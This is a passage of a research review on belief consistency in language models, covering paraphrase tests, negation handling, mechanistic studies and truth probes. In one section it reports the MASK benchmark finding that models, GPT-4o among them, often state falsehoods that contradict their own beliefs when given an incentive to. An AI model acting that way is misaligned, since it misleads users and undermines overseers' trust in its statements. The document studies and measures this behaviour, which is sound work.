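| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The rules linking statements to their negations mattered most. On development questions from EntailmentBank, consistency was 90.4% without those rules and 93.8% without the implication rules.

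Unlike BeliefBank, REFLEX barely changed accuracy. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is loose, but a likely reason is that REFLEX had no outside source of true rules. If the model's strongest beliefs are wrong, making the rest agree with them introduces errors. For example, the model accepted that river deltas are a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water. The solver therefore changed a correct answer about deltas to a false one.

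### Does the coherence belong to the model or to the system?

Kassner and colleagues credit the more coherent picture to the "overall system", meaning the model plus its store of beliefs, solver and feedback. That seems right, because Macaw's weights never changed. Without the store, it would contradict itself again on the same questions. The REFLEX study likewise makes no claim about how the model reasons internally.

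Macaw stopped answering that swallows have gills once its input included a reminder that they are not fish, so the link between gills and fish was probably present in the weights but had no effect on the first answer. It is less clear that Macaw had itself classified swallows as non-fish. Kassner and colleagues describe the reminder as the model's previous answer, but they use the same bird to illustrate the solver changing "a swallow is a fish" to false. The gain from on-topic feedback is better evidence that the model contained relevant information that wasn't affecting its answers, because it covers thousands of questions and involves no solver. Kassner and colleagues speculate that this feedback works because the reminders direct the model to important facts or resolve an ambiguity, such as whether "swallow" means the bird.

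Other researchers have tried to put the coherence into the weights. *LoCo-LMs*, a 2025 method described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), trains a model to give high probability to sets of beliefs that satisfy given logical constraints. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues did something similar for paraphrases. They continued BERT-base's training with the loss

L = λL_c + L_MLM

Here L_MLM is the usual penalty for filling a blank wrongly, L_c is a penalty for giving the candidate answers different probabilities under different wordings, and λ sets the balance between them. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Nearly half of the gain in consistency also appeared without L_c, so that part came from more training on such sentences. When they dropped L_MLM instead, consistency rose to 80.8%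 but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

Model and system are harder to separate when the model reasons step by step before it answers. If it checks one answer against another in its reasoning, the same weights produce both the check and the answer.

### Early tests with paraphrases and reversed questions

BERT-large's consistency in ParaRel varied widely by type of fact, from 92% for capitals to 44% for who owns what. The model was also more consistent about facts it could recall, scoring 65.2% when at least one wording produced the right answer and 48.1% when none did. Elazar and colleagues also found that the activations BERT-large computed for the blank clustered mostly by the wording of the sentence, not by its subject.

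In *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) tested whether a model's answers stay consistent when a question is reversed. If a model completes "The capital of Malta is" with "Berlin", it should also name Malta as the country whose capital is Berlin, even though both answers are wrong. Average scores ranged from 2.1% for GPT-2 to 17.1% for a version of T5. The test can count a valid answer as a failure, because many different things could complete a prompt such as "[MASK] is located in Bern". Youssef and colleagues excluded the alternatives listed in LAMA, but they couldn't exclude every one.

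Scores rose sharply when the prompt included a paragraph stating the original fact, for instance from 9.7% to 49.9% for T5-base. As with BeliefBank's feedback, the model did better when the information was in its prompt than when it had to rely on its weights.

### Consistency in larger and newer models

Newer models are more consistent in several respects. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed to know what a model believed before they could say that it had lied. They asked about each proposition three times in a neutral way and, for yes-or-no propositions, added two indirect questions about related details. If the answers disagreed, they recorded the model as having no belief. Larger models passed these checks more often, which Ren and colleagues take as support for treating beliefs as a valid object of study in language models.

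However, some increase in consistency would follow from accuracy alone, because true answers never contradict each other. Imagine a model that answers two wordings of a yes-or-no question independently, each with probability a of being right. The two answers agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement is 58% for a = 0.7, 82% for a = 0.9 and 96% for a = 0.98, even though the calculation assumes no connection between the two answers. In MASK, the models' accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used to train them (a rank correlation of 0.87), so the higher pass rate may partly reflect better knowledge.

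Even when a model has a stable belief, it may not assert it. When Ren and colleagues gave models an incentive to make a false statement, GPT-4o in 44.5% of cases contradicted the belief it had expressed under neutral questioning. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be less honest in this sense.

Rewording a question still changes many answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and filtered out any paraphrases that changed the meaning. They tested 13 models with random sampling switched off, so that only the wording could change the answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% with the original wording and averaged 73.7% across the paraphrases. Its grade varied with the wording on 21% of the questions, but the gains and losses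 largely cancelled out, so the overall score changed little.

Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more stable on average, and so were models that reasoned before answering. From the 0.6-billion-parameter version to the 32-billion-parameter one, the share of questions with mixed grades fell from 48% to 16% on school mathematics but rose from 8% to 35% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The small model got none of the original SimpleQA questions right, so its grades had little room to vary. Faghih and colleagues compare grades here (correct, incorrect or not attempted), so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

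Refusing to answer also produces high consistency. Llama 3.1 8B received mixed grades on only 4% of SimpleQA questions, and it declined to answer about 95% of those in a subset. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes the same loophole for negation. It defines a violation as the amount by which a model's probabilities for affirming a claim and its negation add up to more than 1:

v = max(0, p(φ) + p(not-φ) − 1)

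A model that gives each statement a probability of 0.1 has a violation of zero, even though it hardly commits to any answer. A consistency score should therefore be reported with how often the model commits to an answer.

A model can also be consistently wrong. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence in front of each question and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. For instance, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. Stable answers were more often correct. On simple arithmetic problems, stability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.861 for agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt. On high-school statistics, stability's AUROC was only 0.597, and models kept giving the same wrong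 answer to a sizeable group of questions. Stability was a better guide to correctness in larger models, though even the strongest models were not fully stable.

Repeating one answer is a weaker achievement than getting related facts right. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Illusions of Confidence?* with the model Qwen3-30B. They chose 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When misleading context came before a question, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

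Xu and colleagues then scored each fact by how reliably the model correctly answered roughly eight neighbouring questions, covering prerequisites, implications and related topics. Among facts with perfect agreement on the main question, they compared the top and bottom 35% by this score. Pressure from other agents lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 17.6 points in the top group and 28.8 in the bottom group, and three other models showed the same pattern. The score comes closer than paraphrase tests to measuring the connected beliefs that *BeliefBank* called for. Still, it counts correct answers, so a model simply trained on more text about a topic would also score well.

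Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, look for such connections inside the model, using classifiers trained on its activations. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. To measure the stability of a belief P, they take the other statements the model does not reject and calculate the share of these statements x for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold. They tested 12 models on three subjects and compared beliefs with similar probabilities. In 83.3% of model-subject combinations, the less stable beliefs shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them.

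The probabilities that Dies and colleagues read from the activations also nearly obeyed the laws of a probability system designed for conditional statements, even though no solver had adjusted them. Some of this coherence may have come from the classifier's training rather than from the language model, because the researchers trained the classifier for "Given x, P" on labels taken from a matching logic of conditionals.

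## How current models handle the word "not"

Larger models usually give more consistent answers to reworded questions, but up to 2023 greater size did little to improve how models handled negation and often made it worse. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, asked models to complete negated facts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured how much weight their top predictions gave to known wrong answers such as "painkiller". The error score was 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters, 0.172 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.195 for a version of GPT-3 finetuned to follow instructions. Instruction tuning improved results on most classification tasks, however. On one set of negated sentence pairs, accuracy at judging whether the second sentence follows from the first rose from 52.5% to 76.7%. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023),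 in *This is not a Dataset*, tested open models on about 400,000 sentences. The models classified affirmative sentences well and negative ones poorly. Finetuning raised their scores but did not teach them to handle negation in general.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain how a better-informed model can score worse. They used negated questions with two options, some of them adapted from the negated LAMA set. A model that ignores "not" picks the answer to the ordinary question, which is now the wrong option, so its score falls as its knowledge grows. A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose a model answers a share a of the ordinary questions correctly and applies "not" in a share s of cases:

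accuracy on negated questions = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

If a model's accuracy on ordinary two-choice questions rises from 60% to 90% but it never registers the word "not", its accuracy on the negated versions falls from 40% to 10%. If it registers "not" 90% of the time, its accuracy on them rises from 58% to 82%. Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge grew steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from ordinary ones jumped at a certain size. Scores on negated questions could therefore fall and then rise as models grew. Stronger prompts moved the jump to smaller models.

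Experiments from 2026 show that "not" often has an effect in the right direction, but one too weak to change the model's answer. The formula does not cover this case, because it assumes that a model either applies "not" or ignores it.

### Accuracy and sensitivity in six open models

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open base models with about 7 billion parameters each. Base models are pretrained but not finetuned to follow instructions. The test had 162 questions in four wordings each, making 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should lead to "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should lead to "dog".

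For each pair, the researchers compared the logits of the two answers. Here, Δ is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". The model is accurate on the negated prompt if Δ is above zero there, meaning "dog" has the higher logit. It is sensitive to negation if Δ is higher on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one, whichever answer has the higher logit. The invented numbers below show how a model can be sensitive but inaccurate.

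| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 14 | 9 | −5 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 12 | 11 | −1 |

The ratio between two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. On the affirmative prompt, "frog" is therefore e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as "dog". On the negated prompt, it is e, or about 2.7, times as probable. Adding "not" removes most of the preference for "frog", but the model still gives the wrong answer.

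The real models behaved much like this. The last column of the table shows accuracy on the negated prompts after the researchers disabled part of the network.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
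| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models were about 50% accurate on the negated prompts, which is what guessing between the two answers would give. But "not" shifted their preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, an effect that a test recording only accuracy would miss.

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts any rise in Δ, however small. A model whose Δ rose from −5 to −4.9 would pass. The affirmative prompts also contain "indeed", which may make "frog" more likely, so the shift may not come from "not" alone. As a check, Zhou and colleagues replaced the real answers with random pairs of words and repeated the calculation 500 times for each model. The random pairs never produced as large an average shift, so the effect is specific to relevant answers.

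The result also held when Zhou and colleagues addressed one of the objections to the tests on BERT, that a negated blank has many right answers. They repeated the test with several right and several wrong answers per prompt and compared the average logits of the two groups. Accuracy on negated prompts was slightly higher, at 53% to 64%, and sensitivity was 97% to 99%.

### The effect of late attention

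Some part of these networks evidently counteracts "not". Zhou and colleagues looked for it in attention, the step in each layer that carries information from earlier words to later ones. They disabled attention from a chosen layer onward by letting each word draw only on itself and on the marker that begins the text. The rest of each layer kept working.

Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by 8 to 21 percentage points. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network, and by that layer the models had already reached nearly their full accuracy on affirmative prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late attention follows a shortcut, promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not".

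The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they report accuracy. Even with this advantage, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention accounts for only part of the failure.

In copies of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of pretraining, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the early fall suggests that the shortcut, a preference for the affirmative answer, is learned early in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found a similar curve across models of different sizes. The resemblance makes sense if a network learns which words go together before it learns to apply "not" to them.

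### Constructing "not Y" and suppressing Y

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways a network might complete prompts of the form "an X that is not Y". With suppression, the network first promotes every X and then pushes down the examples that are Y. With construction, it builds a representation of "not Y" that directly promotes suitable answers. For a substance that is not a gas, suppression would push "oxygen" down, whereas construction would turn "not a gas" into something like "solid" or "liquid".

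In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention in the early layers carries information about "not" to the position of Y. By the fourth layer, a simple classifier using only the activations at that position can detect almost perfectly whether the prompt contained "not". Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 of 32 in Llama, then carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Disabling attention around that layer sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling it around layer 17 increased accuracy.

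To find out what the middle layers were passing on, the researchers converted the output of attention directly into scores for words. The promoted words included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The researchers then used a second language model to check the ten most promoted words at each of nine layers. It found a word related to "not Y" in more than 80% of examples. Among the most demoted words, it found one related to Y itself in just over 30%.

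Zhou and colleagues infer that the models do both but rely more on construction. The percentages are weak evidence, because the researchers searched up to 90 words per example and some matches would turn up by chance. But both kinds of match were most common at layer 14, where disabling attention had the largest effect, and chance would not produce that pattern.

Working out which part of a sentence "not" applies to seems to be harder for language models than noticing the word. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) found that models given worked examples in the prompt were imperfect at identifying both negation words and the parts of the sentence they negate. The researchers could extract an internal representation of the task of finding the negation word more easily than one for finding what it negates.

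### How often models repeat an answer under negation

The models in that experiment were small and had no instruction tuning, and they only had to continue a sentence. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of models people use, on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". The questions came from six existing benchmarks. Two contain factual questions, two require reasoning about fictional people from supplied information, and two contain questions about images. A program negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". Removing faulty items left 105,048 examples.

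Researchers asked each model the original question and its negated version separately. If the model got the original right, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version. Answering "Madrid" both times, for example, counted as a repetition.

| Model | Correct on original questions | Repeated the answer under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
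| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B (text only) | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

The three sizes of Gemma 3 reverse the older trend, with the largest repeating its answers far less often than the smallest. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, did no better than Gemma 3 12B. Results also varied widely with the type of question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer to 26% of the questions in one of the image benchmarks, but to 65% in SynthWorlds, one of the two reasoning benchmarks.

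When the models did change their answer, between 87% and 98% of the new answers belonged to the same category as the original, such as another city in place of Madrid. The models had evidently identified what type of answer the question required.

Confidence was one of two factors that made repetition more likely. Across the six open models, the more probable a model's original answer was, the more often the model repeated it under negation, although the strength of this link varied. Yoon and colleagues find this surprising, since someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a city that is not.

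The second was a habit of giving the same substitute answer to different questions. A model that tends to say "Paris" whenever it is asked for a city that is not some country's capital will be right about Spain but wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most frequent answer under negation. Part of this difference may come from how it was measured, because repeated answers also count towards which answer is most frequent.

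### Suppression and substitution

Yoon and colleagues then examined how four of the open models arrive at a new answer, concentrating on cases that Gemma 3 12B handled correctly. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", "not" has its first large effect on the words "the capital of". In the middle layers, the effect reaches the end of the prompt, where it shifts the activations in almost the same direction whatever the question is about. When the researchers subtracted the average shift, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

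The shift does not contain the new answer. It acts more like a general signal that sets off three changes in the layers that follow:

- Some attention heads, which are the separate units that make up attention, normally use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid". They now pay less attention to "Spain".
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons in the feed-forward layers promote particular cities, such as Paris.

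The neurons tend to favour the same few candidates within a category, whatever the original answer is. The network weakens the original answer and strengthens one of these stock alternatives, which usually works because the two are rarely the same. It therefore does not seem to work out which answer to exclude and then choose among the others.

The same changes occurred in failures but were weaker. One attention head in Gemma 3 12B normally directed about 36% of its attention to words like "Spain". When the model handled the negation correctly, that share dropped to 8.6%. When it failed, the share started at 38.1% and was still 17.2% after the "not" was added. In a set of cases where the model had repeated its answer, doubling the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons reduced repetition from 100% to 58.6%.

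This could explain the link with confidence. If "not" weakens the original answer by about the same amount each time, a strongly supported answer is more likely to survive. However, Yoon and colleagues tested one version of this idea and could not confirm it. The attention heads that retrieve the original answer did not support it more strongly in failures than in successes in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B they supported it less strongly in failures. Confidence may come from other parts of the network, or the explanation may be wrong.

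The evidence for a shared signal also varies between models. At the layers the researchers chose for comparison, subtracting the average shift raised the rate at which Qwen3.5 9B returned to its original answer from 1.1% to only 11.6%, and had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting it at an earlier layer worked better in both models. The detailed account is therefore best established for the Gemma models.

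### Training a stronger correction

If "not" already pushes a model the right way but too weakly, training could amplify the push. Yoon and colleagues do this with a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It starts from the model's own logits for the original question and the negated one, and exaggerates the difference between them:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

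When β = 1, the target is the model's current output for the negated question. The method raises β, to a maximum of 20, until another answer leads the original by as much as the original used to lead.

Suppose the logits for "Madrid" and "Paris" are 10 and 6 on the original question, a lead of 4 for "Madrid". On the negated question they are 8 and 7, so "Madrid" is still the model's top answer. Negation lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 1. The training targets multiply these changes by a factor β, which gives 10 − 2β for "Madrid" and 6 + β for "Paris". "Paris" leads by 4 when β reaches 8/3, where the targets are about 4.7 and 8.7. If the original lead for "Madrid" had been larger, the method would have required a larger lead for "Paris". A second part of the training penalises any change in the model's answers to ordinary questions.

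The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the two factual benchmarks and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised finetuning trains the model to give a particular alternative answer. Unlikelihood training only makes the original answer less probable. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer an alternative to the original. The table gives results for the other five benchmarks. Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one.

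| Training | Changed the answer | Changed answers of the right kind | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised finetuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The other methods changed at least as many answers but had side effects. Unlikelihood training and DPO often produced answers of the wrong kind, and supervised finetuning taught the model to reuse a small set of substitutes. ALiT largely avoided these problems, and the model's average score on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

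ALiT did not stop the model from relying on stock alternatives. When the original answer was also the model's favourite substitute, the share of cases in which the model changed its answer rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%. When the two differed, it rose from 53.2% to 67.1%. Both final rates are below the overall rate of 85.0%, so this breakdown must weight the cases differently. It is safer to read it as showing where ALiT helps less, rather than how much it helps.

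The model also improved on image and reasoning questions, although the training used only factual questions. This suggests that the model has one general way of responding to "not" across subjects, and that training can strengthen it.

### How the two accounts fit together

Both studies find that "not" makes a model less likely to give the original answer and more likely to give others. Both also trace the effect of "not" through other words in the prompt to the middle layers. They differ on what the model puts in place of the original answer and on why the model fails.

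The findings on the replacement probably differ because the prompts differ. "Not a gas" describes a group of things with something in common, and English has words for them, such as "solid" and "liquid". A network can learn a representation of that group. "Not the capital of Spain" covers Paris, Lima and every other place except Madrid, and no word or idea unites them. A model that must name one may have to fall back on a familiar city. Construction, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, may therefore depend on the negated phrase having a natural opposite.

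Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a separate shortcut that overrides a working mechanism, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the mechanism itself, which is too weak or favours the wrong candidate. These explanations differ less than they seem to, because a final logit is a sum of contributions from many parts of the network, so "the push towards Madrid is too strong" and "the push away from Madrid is too weak" can describe the same sum. The late attention that promotes "frog" may even consist of ordinary retrieval heads, like those that link Spain to Madrid, that "not" has only partly suppressed. Nobody has yet tested this by running both sets of interventions on the same model and prompts.

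Yoon and colleagues also contrast their models with people. In the accounts they cite, a person first thinks of the original meaning and then uses it to decide what to exclude. This contrast is weaker than it looks because much of the human evidence comes from people judging whether a statement was true, which is a different task from naming something that is not a capital. Yoon and colleagues also cite later research suggesting that people do not always process negation in two separate steps.

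### Is "Madrid" a contradiction?

Suppose a model answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain, and again when asked for something that is not the capital of Spain. If it took both questions literally, it has contradicted itself. On that reading, the repetition rates are strong evidence of incoherence, and they come from much newer models than those Kassner and Schütze tested.

But hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?". A person who read this might assume that the "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid". Chat models have good reason to do the same, since users' questions constantly contain typing errors. The benchmark's screening did not remove such odd questions. A language model checked each negated question, but its instructions were to judge grammar and "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility". The benchmark includes "What is by no means the capital of India?"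 and "Who is never the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?". Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 240 questions, and in only 77% of cases did all three agree on whether the negation properly reversed the original.

Before these experiments, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) suggested in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* that large models might treat a negation word "as a grammatical error" because the version without it is so much more common in their training text. They did not test this conjecture.

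If models treat the "not" as a typing error, that would also explain the link with confidence, because the better known a fact is, the more likely it is that someone asking about it made such an error. The internal evidence cannot rule this out. Yoon and colleagues found that models suppressed the original answer only weakly when they failed, and a network that gave some weight to the possibility of a typing error would presumably do the same.

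Zhou and colleagues used prompts that a person might ordinarily write, such as "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is". The models still preferred the wrong answer in about half of all cases. Mistaking "not" for a writer's slip therefore cannot account for every failure with the word, at least in small base models.

Human answers to the same questions would help to settle the matter, but neither study collected any. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, people only checked the quality of the questions and the marking of the models' answers. Jang, Ye and Seo compared models with three 13-year-olds, who beat the best method for improving the models by 31.3 percentage points on average across ordinary and negated tasks. However, those tasks used explicit instructions such as "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question",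 which nobody would mistake for a slip. The result shows that young people can follow a clear negative instruction that the models of 2022 failed to follow, but it doesn't show how they would answer the question about the capital of Spain.

It is also unclear whether the models could reason before they answered. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the next word, so their models could not reason first. Yoon and colleagues had the open models produce their most probable answer, and do not say whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason first.

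Reasoning in steps can help models handle negation, but not always. When Zhang and colleagues gave models worked examples and had them reason in steps, larger models did better than smaller ones on negated questions in every family tested, including families in which larger models had done worse without such reasoning. In *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* (2026), reasoning in steps raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B on negated questions from 72.8% to 79.3%, but lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 87.6% to 83.4%. An older model, LLaVA-NeXT 8B, got worse at both, and the share of pairs in which it answered both versions correctly fell from 41.4% to 18.3%. A model built for reasoning can do well, as o4-mini's high consistency in Gu and Chen's test shows.

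Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may repeat themselves less often, given the improvement from the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest and the results on reasoning.

Trouble with "not" explains even the real failures better than an unsettled view of the facts does. Yoon and colleagues counted a repetition only if the model had answered the original question correctly, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested chose the right answer to more than 90% of the affirmative prompts. The outputs are still inconsistent with each other, which counts against coherence, but they are weak evidence that the model has no stable view about which city is the capital of Spain.

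### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

Yes-or-no questions let researchers vary the form of a negation while keeping its logical content the same. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on short inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". For example, a prompt might state that Savir must be at the party and then ask whether it follows that he will probably be there. In one comparison, they negated the question with either a prefix ("Is it incorrect that…?") or a separate word ("Is it not correct that…?"), and they assigned both forms the same right answer.

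Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Some of the most capable models in the test had the largest gaps.

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy, "not correct" or "not valid" | Answered "yes" to the prefix form | Answered "yes" to the "not" form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
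| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| All 29 models | 52.3% | 33.6% | | |

Gemma 4 12B's accuracy of 13.7% on a yes-or-no question is far below chance, so confusion alone cannot explain it. The model must have interpreted the question differently, and an obvious candidate is the everyday reading. People often say "Is it not correct that…?" when they expect agreement, and "yes" then means "yes, it is correct". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the form is ambiguous for this reason. If the answer key followed the everyday reading, the right and wrong answers would swap. Gemma 4 12B would then score about 86%, Sonnet 4.6 about 82% and Opus 4.7 about 79%, all at least as good as their scores with the prefix.

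For these models, most of the gap probably reflects a sensible interpretation of the question. Average accuracy fell to 29.2% on "Does it not follow that…?", probably largely for the same reason, since that form is also a conventional way to seek agreement. The smaller models' results are harder to interpret because many of them favoured either "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues collected no human answers, so we don't know how people would read each form.

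Clearer wording reduced the accuracy lost to negation but did not eliminate it. Across all the models, accuracy was 71.0% for questions that began "Is it true that…?" and 58.4% for those that began "Is it false that…?", which does not read as a request for agreement. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the difference of about 12.5 points applies mostly to immediate answers.

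## Classifiers that read truth from a model's activations, tested on negated sentences

Researchers can use activation probes to look for a model's view of a fact without relying on its answers to questions that contain "not". A probe that reads truth should give "Paris is in France" a high score and "Paris is not in France" a low one, even if the model answers questions about Paris badly. In 2023, probes that had looked accurate failed this test, and researchers have since argued about whether the problem was in the probes or the models.

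### How to build a truth probe

Most experiments follow the same four steps.

1. Collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, about half of them true, and label each one.
2. Run each statement through the model and record one layer's activations for the last token. In a left-to-right model, only these can reflect the whole sentence.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The model's weights stay fixed, and the classifier never receives the text.
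4. Test the classifier on statements left out of its training, preferably about other topics.

A linear classifier can turn its weighted sum of the activations h into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w define a direction in activation space. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

Punctuation can affect the result. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both sentences end in the same token, the full stop, so any difference in the activations there must come from what the network computed earlier. Without the full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and the probe can pick up the word itself. In that case, the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 before the first layer had computed anything,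 instead of the expected 0.5.

### Accurate on affirmative sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifiers were small networks with three hidden layers, which are more powerful than linear classifiers. Azaria and Mitchell trained each one on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

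At the best of the five layers Azaria and Mitchell tried, the classifier's average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, two open models from Meta. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with BERT's activations. OPT-6.7b also scored 54% when they asked it to judge the statements after a few worked examples, so its activations contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

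The probes did less well on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, because they labelled too many of them as true. Accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. A stricter threshold, chosen using a separate part of the data, raised the best accuracy to 71%.

Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contained few negated sentences. They also list the probe's scores for a handful of extra statements, including "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both statements are false, and the probe correctly gave them low scores, but a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have been right about these two.

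### Levinstein and Herrmann's negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers. They then negated statements from two topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true. The table gives the probes' accuracy at three late layers. The "affirmative training" columns are for probes trained only on affirmative statements from outside the test topic. The "extended training" columns are for probes also trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements and the negated statements from the other topic.

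| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, affirmative training | Negated facts, extended training | Companies | Negated companies, affirmative training | Negated companies, extended training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Probes trained on affirmative sentences did worse than guessing in five of the six tests on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other property that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences.

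A probe's accuracy on negated sentences helps show which property it detects. The probe at layer 60 labeled 82.6% of the affirmative facts correctly. If it detected truth, it should label roughly 83% of the negated ones correctly. If it detected only whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, it would give each negated sentence the same label as the affirmative version, and accuracy would drop to about 17%. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might instead detect "true and contains no negation", in which case it would label every negated sentence false and score about 50%. The actual score was 40.8%, which rules out the first possibility and falls between the scores expected from the other two.

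The results with extended training are also hard to explain if the classifiers detect truth. The training data included "The earth orbits the sun", labelled as true, and hundreds of negated sentences about companies, but the classifiers still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly.

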